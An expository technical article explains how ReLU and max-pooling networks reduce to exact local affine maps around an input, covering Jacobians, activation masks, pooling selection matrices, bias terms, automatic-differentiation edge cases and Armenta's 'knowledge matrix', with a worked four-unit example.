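# Local linearisation of ReLU and max-pool networks: what it shows about sensitivity to inputs, and where it fails

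## What it means to linearise a network around an input

Local linearisation replaces a neural network, near one chosen input, with a simpler function that multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. This function shows how the output changes when the input changes a little. For most functions, such a replacement is only approximate. For networks that consist of weighted sums, ReLU units and max-pooling (all explained below), it is exact near almost any input, and it stays exact until the input has moved far enough to switch some unit inside the network.

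### Layers, scores and derivatives

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) defines the basic unit of a layer. The unit receives the outputs x₁, …, xₙ of the layer before it, computes the weighted sum s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and passes on max{0, s}. The numbers wᵢ are the weights and b is the bias. The function max{0, s} is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If s is positive, the unit is on and passes s through unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and local linearisation then holds them fixed and varies only the input.

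The weighted sums for a whole layer are Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. The convolutional layers of image networks have the same form, but their W has many repeated entries because they apply one small set of weights at every position of the image. Max-pooling instead divides the units into groups, called windows, and passes on only the largest value in each. For example, a window holding 7, 2, 0 and 3 becomes 7.

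The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Linearisation normally stops at the logits, partly because the softmax is curved everywhere. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives another reason to prefer logits when searching for an image that is typical of a class. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" has fallen, even if the logit for "dog", which concerns only that class, stays the same.

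The word "linear" needs some care. Strictly, a linear map is a matrix times the input, Jx, so an input of zero always gives an output of zero. An affine map adds a constant: Jx + c. The literature says "piecewise linear" and "linear region" where it means affine, and the habit is too well established to fight, but the constant will matter later. Affine maps have one convenient property, which is that applying one after another gives an affine map again:

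W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Without nonlinear steps, a network would reduce to a single affine map however many layers it had, as Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) point out in *Mad Max*. ReLUs and max-pooling make the network nonlinear.

The gradient of one output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input coordinate. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that coordinate changes. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the outputs. A classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,000 input numbers, roughly the dimensions of the ImageNet photograph-labelling task, has a Jacobian with 150 million entries at each input. A single row takes little compute, though, because backpropagation, the procedure used to find derivatives during training, computes it in one backward pass through the network.

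If δ is the change to the input, the first-order Taylor expansion predicts the new output:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

Measuring the size of δ requires a norm. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the l2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (3, −4), these are 7, 5 and 4. If δ is a change to an image, a small l∞ norm means that no pixel has changed much, although every pixel may have changed a little. A small l1 norm limits the total change but still allows one pixel to change a lot.

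### One unit with one kink

The network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) has one input and one unit. Its output is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 1.

At x = 3, ReLU(x − 1) has output 2 and derivative 1, so its first-order Taylor expansion is 2 + (x − 3), which simplifies to x − 1. This equals the function exactly for every x ≥ 1. Below the kink at x = 1, the error grows as x decreases. At x = 0.5, for example, the expansion gives −0.5 but the true output is 0. By contrast, the first-order expansion of x², which is curved, is wrong at 3 + δ by δ² for every nonzero step δ from 3.

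At x = 0, on the flat side, the output and the derivative are both 0, so the expansion predicts 0 everywhere. This is correct up to x = 1 and wrong beyond it, by 2 at x = 3. The two affine maps, 0·x + 0 and 1·x − 1, are each exact on their own side of the kink. At x = 1 the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the derivative does not exist and software picks a value by convention. The choice seldom matters, because the kinks take up no volume in the input space. They are why we say "almost every input" rather than "every input".

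### Activation patterns and linear regions

A real network has thousands or millions of such switches. The activation pattern of an input records which ReLUs are on and which unit has the largest value in each max-pooling window. A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Within a region, each ReLU either always passes its sum through unchanged or always outputs zero, and each max-pooling window always copies the value of the same unit. The network is therefore a chain of affine maps, which is itself a single affine map, called the local affine map of that region. The next section derives its matrix formula.

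The same reasoning gives the shape of the regions. A first-layer unit switches where w·x + b = 0. This equation describes a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and in general a flat surface called a hyperplane, which divides the input space into an "on" side and an "off" side. Three such units on two inputs could have 2³ = 8 patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most 7 pieces, so at least one pattern never occurs. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how the hyperplane of a second-layer unit, traced back to the input, folds each time it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. Within any one region there are no folds and every switching condition is a linear inequality in x, so each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid that may extend to infinity.

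*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear. This can give different regions from a definition based on activation patterns. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one unit on for positive x and the other on for negative x, but its output is x on both sides. It has two regions by activation pattern but only one by the paper's definition. The pattern definition is more convenient for linearisation because anyone running the network can read off the pattern directly. Every kink in the output lies on a boundary between patterns, though some boundaries, like the one in this example, have no kink.

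### Three neighbouring ideas

Several other techniques replace a network with a linear function and are easily confused with local linearisation. The function ReLU(x − 1) is enough to show how they differ.

Researchers who study training often linearise a network in its weights rather than in its input. Suppose the unit is ReLU(wx + b), with w = 1 and b = −1. At x = 3, the derivative with respect to the input is w, which is 1, while the derivative with respect to the weight is x, which is 3. The neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for analysing very wide networks during training, uses derivatives with respect to the weights. These measure how the output would respond if training nudged the parameters, not how it would respond to a change in the input. The two Jacobians also have different shapes. *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (2019)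 studies a weight Jacobian with Kn rows and kd columns, for a network with k hidden units, d inputs and K classes on n training examples. The input Jacobian of the same network at one example has K rows and d columns.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples perturbed versions of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to samples near the original. It uses no derivatives. Suppose the input is x = 1.5 and the samples are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, equally weighted for simplicity. The outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the best-fitting line has slope 0.75, whereas the true slope at 1.5 is 1. The fitted line also passes through 0.67 at the input, where the network's output is 0.5. The fit averages over a neighbourhood that includes the kink, which may be what a user wants, but the result depends on how widely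 one samples. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) counts LIME among the approximate methods for this reason and contrasts them with the exact Jacobian.

Verification methods try to prove that no input in a given set can change a network's decision. Many do this by bounding the network above and below with linear functions over the whole set. For example, when x is between 0 and 3, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and 2x/3. These bounds hold on both sides of the kink at x = 1, but they can be loose. At the kink itself, the upper bound is 2/3 and the function is 0. The local affine map is exact inside its region, but it is not guaranteed to match or bound the network elsewhere.

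### Where the idea came from

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), which made the case for ReLUs in deep networks, contains the central observation. Each input activates a subset of the units, and the output is a linear function of the input until a change is large enough to alter that subset. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio describe the network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters, an idea they credit to Nair and Hinton. They used it mainly as an argument about training, because derivatives pass through active units without shrinking as they do in units that saturate.

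Two years later Simonyan and colleagues used the derivative to explain a classifier's output. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is wᵀI + b and where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For a deep network they replaced w with the gradient of the class score at the given image. The saliency map shows the absolute value of that gradient at each pixel, taking the largest across the colour channels, and does not use the constant b. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for that year's competition winner, a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, without object locations. They presented the linear formula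 as an approximation to a "highly non-linear" score, but it is exact inside the linear region if the network has only affine layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

Other researchers counted the regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N regions, one per activation pattern. Pascanu and colleagues showed that depth sharply raises the number a network can achieve. Their lower bound, in the form given in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), implies that some network with two inputs and five layers of 20 units has at least 2,110,000 regions. The same 100 units in a single layer can produce at most 5,051. Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the bound and explained the growth as folding. For example, a layer that computes |x₁| and |x₂| maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, so any kink that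 a later layer adds there appears in all four quadrants of the input.

These figures are maxima over all possible weights, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a deep ReLU network can have more regions than every shallow one of equal size only if it has more units than inputs. Someone using the local map needs to know how far a particular input lies from the edge of its region, and even an exact count of regions does not give that distance.

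Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, examined the affine maps on the regions rather than counting the regions. They wrote their networks without biases, so the constant disappears and the output equals the Jacobian times the input. For one output at a time, they stacked the gradients from many data points as rows of a matrix and used its singular values to see how many independent directions the gradients span. If the network were linear, all the rows would be identical and would span a single direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their score for this spread rose from 5.99 with one layer to 21.40 with four, while accuracy rose only from 53.94% to 56.34%.

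Balestriero and Baraniuk gave the most general statement by connecting networks to splines, which are functions built from simple pieces. ReLU is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and s, and max-pooling over a window of four is the largest of four. They proved that any composition of such layers is an affine spline, with one affine map, including its bias term, in each region. The result covers convolutional networks and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They interpret each row of the matrix as a template for one class. The network scores an image for each class by taking its inner product with that class's template and adding a constant, and the templates change from region to region.

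### Where the map is exact, and what it omits

Two questions decide how much the local affine map is worth to someone who wants to understand a network's sensitivity.

The linear map is exact throughout the linear region containing the input, but that region may be large or tiny. The changes people care about, such as noise in a photograph or a deliberate attempt to fool the classifier, may cross many region boundaries. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of zero at x = 0.9, so its linearisation there predicts no change in output when x increases by 0.5, but the output rises from 0 to 0.4.

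Even inside the region, reporting only the slope of the map omits its constant term. At x = 3 the slope times the input is 3 and the output is 2; the missing −1 comes from the bias. Published work handles this term in different ways. Arcadia Science fixes all biases at zero so that the Jacobian alone reproduces the output almost to machine precision. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, write the network on each region as a product of active weights times the input, with no constant, which is exact only if the biases contribute nothing. A saliency map also drops the constant, so it does not show how much of the score comes from the constant rather than the pixels.

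## Replacing ReLU and max-pooling with fixed matrices

Running a ReLU network on an input determines the activation pattern. Holding that pattern fixed linearises the network at that input, leaving only matrix multiplications and vector additions. The product of the matrices is the Jacobian J of the local affine map.

### The example network

A network with two inputs, four ReLU units and one output is enough to show every step. One max-pooling window outputs p₁, the larger value of units 1 and 2, and another outputs p₂, the larger value of units 3 and 4. The network's output is f = 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5. At the input (2, 1), the network computes the following values.

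| Unit | Weighted sum | At (2, 1) | After ReLU | In its window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2 | 2 | loses to unit 2 |
| 2 | z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 3 | wins, so p₁ = 3 |
| 3 | z₃ = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 | 2 | 2 | wins, so p₂ = 2 |
| 4 | z₄ = x₂ − 3 | −2 | 0 | loses to unit 3 |

The output is 2·3 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the input moves only a little, units 2 and 3 stay on and keep winning, so p₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and p₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2. Substituting these gives the local affine map:

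f = 2(2x₁ − x₂) − (−x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) + 0.5 = 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5.

Near (2, 1), the output therefore rises by 5 per unit of x₁ and falls by 4 per unit of x₂. Substituting by hand is impractical for a network with a million units, but matrices can express the same calculation for a network of any size.

### Turning each layer into a matrix

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) derived the matrices for the common layers of an image classifier in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They wanted to find the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's decision. Inside a single linear region, this is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods can solve. To set it up, they needed the affine map of each region they visited.

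Several kinds of layer, including fully connected and convolutional ones, are already affine and need no replacement. Average pooling over a window of four multiplies by a matrix whose row for that window has four entries of 1/4 and zeros elsewhere. Batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the values in each channel of a network, is affine only in evaluation mode, the setting for using a trained network. It then computes

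γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where the mean μ and variance σ² are constants saved from training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode μ and σ² come from the current batch of inputs and change with them, so the formula is no longer affine in the input.

A ReLU layer multiplies each weighted sum by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. At a fixed input, this is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, often called a mask. In the example at (2, 1), D has 1, 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal. In a convolutional network, the mask can multiply the layer's output entry by entry, so there is no need to build the large matrix. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) uses this form.

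A mask alone is enough for the ReLU because both of its straight pieces pass through the origin. The same is true of the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope such as 0.01, so its D has 0.01 in place of 0. Some other piecewise linear functions also need an offset. Hard-tanh, for example, returns z between −1 and 1 and cuts off everything outside that range. At z = 2 its output is 1 and its slope is 0, so its affine form there is 0·z + 1. Multiplying by the ratio of output to input, 1/2, would give the right value at z = 2 but the wrong derivative. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tried this substitution on a small hard-tanh network at 200 random inputs and found that entries of the resulting matrix differed from those of the true Jacobian by as much as 7.8. For ReLU and leaky ReLU, the two matrices agreed up to rounding error.

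Max-pooling becomes a selection matrix S, with one row per window and one column per unit. Each row has a 1 in the column of the unit with the largest value in that window and zeros elsewhere. At (2, 1), S has the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so it copies the values of units 2 and 3 and discards the others.

With W₁ and b₁ for the weights and biases of the four units, and W₂ = (2, −1) and b₂ = 0.5 for the output, the whole network near (2, 1) is

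f(x) = W₂SD(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The product W₂SD is (0, 2, −1, 0). The rows of W₁ for units 2 and 3 are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so

J = W₂SDW₁ = 2·(2, −1) − 1·(−1, 2) = (5, −4),

as before. The remaining terms, W₂SDb₁ + b₂, add up to the constant −1.5, which the next section takes apart. A network with L affine layers has one D for each ReLU layer and one S for each pooling layer:

J = W_L S_{L−1} D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … S₁ D₁ W₁.

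Where a layer has no pooling, its S drops out of the product.

### Skip connections and paths

The layers of a residual network do not form a single chain. In the usual block, the network adds the block's input to the output of the block's own layers. If those layers have the matrix G in the current region, the whole block has the matrix I + G, where I is the identity matrix. Two such blocks in a row give

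(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁,

with one term for each route through the pair: around both blocks, through either one, or through both.

Croce and colleagues handle skip connections by letting each layer take the outputs of all earlier layers as its input. They then work forwards, writing each layer as an affine function of the original image. Armenta instead computes the entry of J for output k and input i as a sum over every path from i to k. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on and every pooling window along it selects the unit the path came from; otherwise it contributes zero. In the example, x₁ reaches the output through unit 2 with 2 × 2 = 4 and through unit 3 with (−1) × (−1) = 1, for a total of 5. The path through unit 1 would add 1 × 2, but the pooling window did not select unit 1.

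Path sums also apply to networks whose branches split and later rejoin. In these sums, a switch changes the Jacobian J by opening some paths and closing others. Listing every path is not a practical way to compute J, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer.

### Why backpropagation returns J exactly

D and S depend on the input, so it may seem wrong to treat them as constants when differentiating. Consider a single ReLU written as d·z, where d is its switch (0 or 1) and z is its weighted sum. The product rule gives the derivative

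d·z′ + d′·z.

Inside a linear region, d does not change, so d′ is 0 and only d·z′ remains. The same is true for every entry of every D and S in the network. Holding these matrices fixed and differentiating the rest therefore gives the exact derivative everywhere except at the boundaries between regions, where d jumps and has no derivative. These boundaries take up no volume. The method would not work if the factors varied smoothly with the input, as they do in a transformer, because the d′·z term would then contribute.

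Backpropagation multiplies the same matrices starting from the output. In the example, it starts with the number 1. Multiplying by W₂ gives (2, −1), one number per pooling window. Multiplying by S places the 2 at unit 2 and the −1 at unit 3, giving (0, 2, −1, 0), and D leaves this unchanged because both units are on. Multiplying by W₁ then gives (5, −4). Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, so the computer never needs to multiply two matrices. This operation, called a vector–Jacobian product in automatic differentiation, multiplies a chosen row vector by J without writing out J. A row vector with a 1 for one output and 0 for all the others gives that output's row of J, so a network with 1,000 outputs needs 1,000 backward passes for the full Jacobian.

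In *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation*, Chen, Saporta and colleagues (2019) used this approach to find the local maps of two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101. They computed J with one backward pass per class, then subtracted Jx from the output to get the constant. The method also works from any intermediate layer, because the layers after it compute a piecewise affine function of their input.

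One can also build J column by column. With D and S frozen and the biases left out, one sends through the network a vector with a 1 for one input coordinate and 0 for the rest, and the output is that coordinate's column of J. This takes one forward pass per input coordinate, or about 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph. Armenta timed part of each computation on a CPU and extrapolated to a whole image, estimating about 8,475 seconds by columns and about 29 seconds by rows. Building J by rows is faster for any classifier with far fewer classes than pixels.

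Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Croce and colleagues needed the affine map of every hidden unit as well as of the outputs, because the hidden units determine where the region ends. Their largest network had over 2.8 million units, so for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the maps would have about 8.6 billion coefficients. They avoided storing the matrices of these maps because their solver needed only the products of those matrices with vectors.

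This method works only if all the passes share one activation pattern. Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, breaks this if left on, because each pass then makes its own random choice of units. When Armenta left it on in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the reconstructed outputs differed from the true ones by up to 0.9 times the largest logit. Putting the network in evaluation mode solves this by turning dropout off, and also keeps the batch-normalisation constants fixed.

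### What max-pooling adds

When a ReLU switches off, the paths through it become inactive. When a different unit becomes the maximum in a max-pooling window, the active paths switch from the old maximum to the new one, and the gradient flows through the new paths.

To see this in the example, keep x₁ at 2 and raise x₂ from 1. Unit 2 falls and unit 1 rises until they tie at x₂ = 1.5, where both equal 2.5. Beyond that point unit 1 wins, and the map becomes

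f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (−x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) + 0.5 = 3x₁ − 3.5.

The gradient jumps from (5, −4) to (3, 0). The output no longer responds to x₂, even though x₂ feeds every unit, because the effects through units 1 and 3 now cancel. Units 1, 2 and 3 stayed on and unit 4 stayed off, so a record of which ReLUs are on would not show the change. The jump happens on the line x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, where units 1 and 2 are equal and the max-pool switches from one to the other.

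The output itself does not jump. At (2, 1.5) both maps give 2.5 because the two tied units pass on the same value.

By Armenta's formula, J changes by u(v_b − v_a)ᵀ when a pooling window switches winner, where u is the vector of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the value the window passes on, and v_a and v_b are the gradients of the old and new winners with respect to the input. In the example u is 2, v_a is (2, −1) and v_b is (1, 1), so J changes by 2·(−1, 2) = (−2, 4), from (5, −4) to (3, 0). When a ReLU switches on, the change is uvᵀ, where u is now the vector of derivatives of the outputs with respect to that unit's value and v is the gradient of its pre-activation with respect to the input. When it switches off, the change is −uvᵀ. Pooling and ReLU changes both have rank one, so the gradients of all the outputs move along the same direction in input space, by different amounts.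 Armenta checked a calculation based on these jumps on more than 1,000 boundary crossings and found errors of at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Pooling also removes active units from the local map. At (2, 1), unit 1 is on with value 2, but it has no effect on the output because unit 2 is larger. At (0.8, 0), unit 1 is off, so the activation pattern is different, yet the map is still 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5. Knowing which units are active is therefore not enough to reconstruct J. In a two-by-two window, at most one of the four units can pass a gradient back.

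Sending the whole gradient to the largest input suits some tasks better than others. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) uses max-pooling to detect false statements by language models. The detector receives a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, passes each list through a shared ReLU layer, and keeps the largest value of each feature across the tokens. For each feature, the token with the largest value receives all of the gradient at the pooled value, whereas average pooling over 100 tokens would give each token a hundredth of it. Fujikawa and Sato prove that when only s of the T tokens are informative, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the detector's weights is larger under max-pooling by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)². The proof assumes that the other tokens give exactly zero, which is a strong simplification.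 The gradient can understate sensitivity, because a token that falls just short of the maximum on every feature gets zero gradient, even though a small change to it might give it the largest value on some feature.

Although the effects differ, max-pooling introduces no new kind of function. The identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

turns a window of two into one ReLU, and repeating it handles larger windows. A change of winner is then a ReLU switching at a − b = 0. The selection matrix is still the more convenient form, since software already stores the position of each winner.

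### Kinks and ties

At the boundary of a region, either a ReLU's weighted sum is exactly zero or two values in a pooling window tie for the maximum, and the local map may not be unique. All the boundaries lie within a finite number of hyperplanes, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of falling on a boundary.

Ties between units that are both off do fill a volume of input space, but they are harmless. At (5, 1) in the example, units 3 and 4 are both off, so their window holds two zeros. S can select either one without changing the map there, 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, because D has already replaced both with zero.

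Real inputs do not come from a continuous distribution, though, and harmful ties can occur in practice. On a patch of overexposed sky where all the pixels are identical, a convolution gives the same value at neighbouring positions, so units in the pooling window that follows may tie. Software still has to choose a derivative in such cases. According to Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Croce and colleagues chose 1 in their derivation. For a pooling tie, PyTorch takes the unit with the lowest index. At (2, 1.5), where units 1 and 2 tie, this rule gives (3, 0), the correct gradient on one side of the boundary.

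Sometimes the convention gives a wrong derivative. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1 at zero. Automatic differentiation assigns slope 0 to both ReLUs there and returns 0. It also returns 0 at the kink in ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), where the slope is ½ on the left and 1 on the right, so the result is not even between the two. Lee and colleagues also construct a function that equals x plus a constant but has a pair of cancelling kinks at every number the computer can represent. Automatic differentiation can then return a wrong slope at every input a program could supply. Ordinary networks do not look like this contrived function, but it shows that correctness almost everywhere on the real numbers does not guarantee correctness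 on floating-point numbers.

Bias terms help with derivatives in the weights and biases. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative with respect to these parameters wherever one exists. Convolutional layers usually fall outside the theorem because many positions share one bias. More importantly here, the theorem does not extend to derivatives with respect to the input. Armenta's example is

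g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1,

which has a bias in every unit and equals x everywhere. At x = 1, software returns a slope of 0. Moving the input takes both ReLUs through zero together, and their kinks cancel. Moving just one of the biases takes only one ReLU through zero, so the network is not differentiable in its biases at that point and the theorem has nothing to guarantee.

Exact zeros occur more often at lower numerical precision. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same batches. They set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other. In 32-bit arithmetic, the copies stayed identical until iteration 65, when a weighted sum came out as exactly zero and their weights began to differ. In 64-bit arithmetic, the copies stayed identical. The team also tested 1,000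 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, going through the whole dataset with each. The choice of derivative at zero changed at least one gradient for every set of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40% of them in 32-bit, and for none in 64-bit.

These figures overstate the risk for a single input, because a setting was counted as affected if even one batch in the dataset was. They also concern gradients with respect to weights, but an exact zero before a ReLU affects the input gradient through the same entry of D. Double precision is therefore a sensible default when the Jacobian at a particular input matters, although it does not remove ties caused by identical pixels.

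### The knowledge matrix

Armenta arranges the local affine map as a single table with one row per class, which he calls the knowledge matrix:

M(x) = [J diag(x) | c].

Here diag(x) multiplies each column of J by the value of its input coordinate, and the last column holds the constant c. At (2, 1) the example's matrix has one row, (10, −4 | −1.5), whose entries add up to the output, 4.5. The columns before the last are the attribution known as gradient × input. The matrix therefore contains no information beyond J, x and c, as Armenta says.

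The idea comes from earlier work that described a network as a directed graph, with a vertex for each neuron and an arrow for each weight, and multiplied the layers together to get the matrix. Armenta uses path sums to extend this to skip connections and parallel branches. The earlier work also did not cover max-pooling, because a pooling vertex takes a maximum and the theory required a weighted sum. Armenta therefore inserts the selection matrix S(x) at each pooling layer. This matrix passes the selected value through unchanged, so each row of M still adds up to the correct logit.

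M is preferable to a list of hidden activations because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the example, if we multiply the weights and biases of units 1 and 2 by 10 and reduce the output's weight on p₁ from 2 to 0.2, p₁ at (2, 1) rises from 3 to 30, but the output is still 4.5 and the local map is still 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5. Reordering the units of a layer also changes the list of activations without changing the function. Armenta proves that any two networks computing the same function in a neighbourhood of x have the same M(x), even if their architectures differ, provided that x is not on a region boundary of either network. Without this condition, the matrices can differ. At x = 1, the plain identity function has the matrix (1 | 0), while g(x) above has (0 | 1).

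The proof is short because J and c depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. Conversely, if no input coordinate is zero, M(x) determines J and c. If a coordinate is zero, its column in M(x) is also zero, so J shows the sensitivity to that input but M(x) does not. This matters for images with black pixels.

The invariance does not hold when the input is measured differently. Suppose a preprocessing step adds 1 to x₁ and the network's biases compensate. The function of the original data and J stay the same, but the local map in the new coordinate x₁′ = x₁ + 1 is 5x₁′ − 4x₂ − 6.5. The row of M changes from (10, −4 | −1.5) to (15, −4 | −6.5). Its entries still sum to 4.5, but 5 has moved from the constant to the first input.

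Armenta compared three ways of computing J: multiplying the masked matrices, sending basis vectors forwards, and backpropagation. In double precision, all three agreed to rounding error on a small network. Forward passes and backpropagation also agreed to rounding error on AlexNet with random weights and 64 × 64 images. Mathematically, each row sum of M equals its logit, but in single precision the match is only approximate, and the errors were greater in large networks. Over 11,024 evaluations of ResNet-152, the largest gap in each evaluation had a median of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.295. An error of that size could reverse the order of two nearly tied classes.

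He also tested the invariance by reordering 2,048 channels of ResNet-152, which leaves the function unchanged. The knowledge matrices moved by a median distance of about 0.005, which he attributes to finite-precision arithmetic. On average, they moved 0.10% to 0.14% as far as they did under adversarial perturbations, whereas the activations before the last layer moved about as far under the reordering as under an attack. This makes M the safer choice for comparing networks whose weights differ. However, hidden activations did better in five of the six detectors of adversarial images he tried.

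## How bias terms enter the local map

At (2, 1), the example network computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5, although none of its units has a bias of −1.5. The constant −1.5 is the effective bias c, the sum of what all the network's biases add to the output in the current region.

### From each bias to the output

With the activation pattern frozen, everything above a given layer is one fixed matrix, and that matrix carries the layer's biases to the output. In the example, c = W₂SDb₁ + b₂. In a network with L affine layers, each bias vector b_l gets its own product of frozen matrices:

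c = b_L + Σ_{l<L} (W_L S_{L−1} D_{L−1} … W_{l+1} S_l D_l) b_l.

At (2, 1), W₂SD is (0, 2, −1, 0) and the biases of the four units are −1, 0, 2 and −3. Their contributions are 0, 0, −2 and 0, and the output bias of 0.5 brings the total to −1.5. Units 1 and 4 contribute nothing because max-pooling does not select them. Adding the 6 from gradient × input gives the output, 4.5.

D and S differ between regions, so c does too. Where unit 1 has a larger value than unit 2, unit 1's bias enters c with weight 2, and c is −3.5. At (5, 1), units 3 and 4 are off, only the output bias contributes to c, and c is 0.5.

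Finding the weights on the biases requires no extra computation, because the derivative of the output with respect to a unit's bias equals its derivative with respect to the unit's weighted sum. Backpropagation already computes these derivatives, here (0, 2, −1, 0), just before it multiplies by W₁.

The output can be split in the same way starting from any hidden layer. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes a class score as the sum of each value in a layer times its gradient, plus the contributions of the biases above that layer. In the example, units 2 and 3 have values 3 and 2, which contribute 6 and −2, and the output bias adds 0.5. For a photograph of a gazelle, the image classifier ResNet-50 gave the gazelle class a score of 18.3, but in many layers the values times their gradients added up to a negative number, so the biases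 above those layers contributed more than 18.3.

### What biases affect

For a change δ that stays inside the region, the constant cancels:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = (J(x + δ) + c) − (Jx + c) = Jδ.

Moving the input from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) raises the output by 0.5, whatever c is. So c is needed to explain why the output is 4.5, but not how the output responds to small changes.

Biases also determine where the region boundaries lie, so changing a bias that contributes nothing to the output at an input can still change the gradient there. Unit 1's bias adds nothing to c at (2, 1), but raising it from −1 to above 0 would give unit 1 the largest value in its window and change the gradient from (5, −4) to (3, 0).

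The output bias is an exception because it doesn't move any boundary. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider w₁ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, whose input gradient is unaffected by small changes in b₀ and by any change in b₁. They see this as a weakness of gradient maps, because a common test of an explanation method is to randomise the network's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. But a map meant to show only sensitivity to the input should not depend on b₁.

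### The full-gradient identity

The proof that the gradient accounts for the whole output of a bias-free network uses positive homogeneity, the property that f(kx) = k f(x) for every k above 0. Multiplying a layer's input by k multiplies its weighted sums by k. A ReLU passes the factor on, since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z), and so does max-pooling, since the largest value in a window is still the largest after scaling. The factor k therefore reaches the output. Differentiating both sides of f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k gives ∇f(kx)·x = f(x), and setting k = 1 gives

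f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

If we delete the biases from the example, the output at (3, 1) is 2·5 − 1 = 9. The gradient there is (4, −3), and 4·3 − 3·1 is also 9. (The point (2, 1) no longer works as an illustration, because without biases units 1 and 2 tie there. Deleting the biases has moved a boundary onto it.)

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the result to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the same argument gives

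f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b,

where b lists every bias in the network. The second term is c. In the example, doubling both the input (2, 1) and all the biases doubles the output from 4.5 to 9, whereas doubling the input alone gives 10.5.

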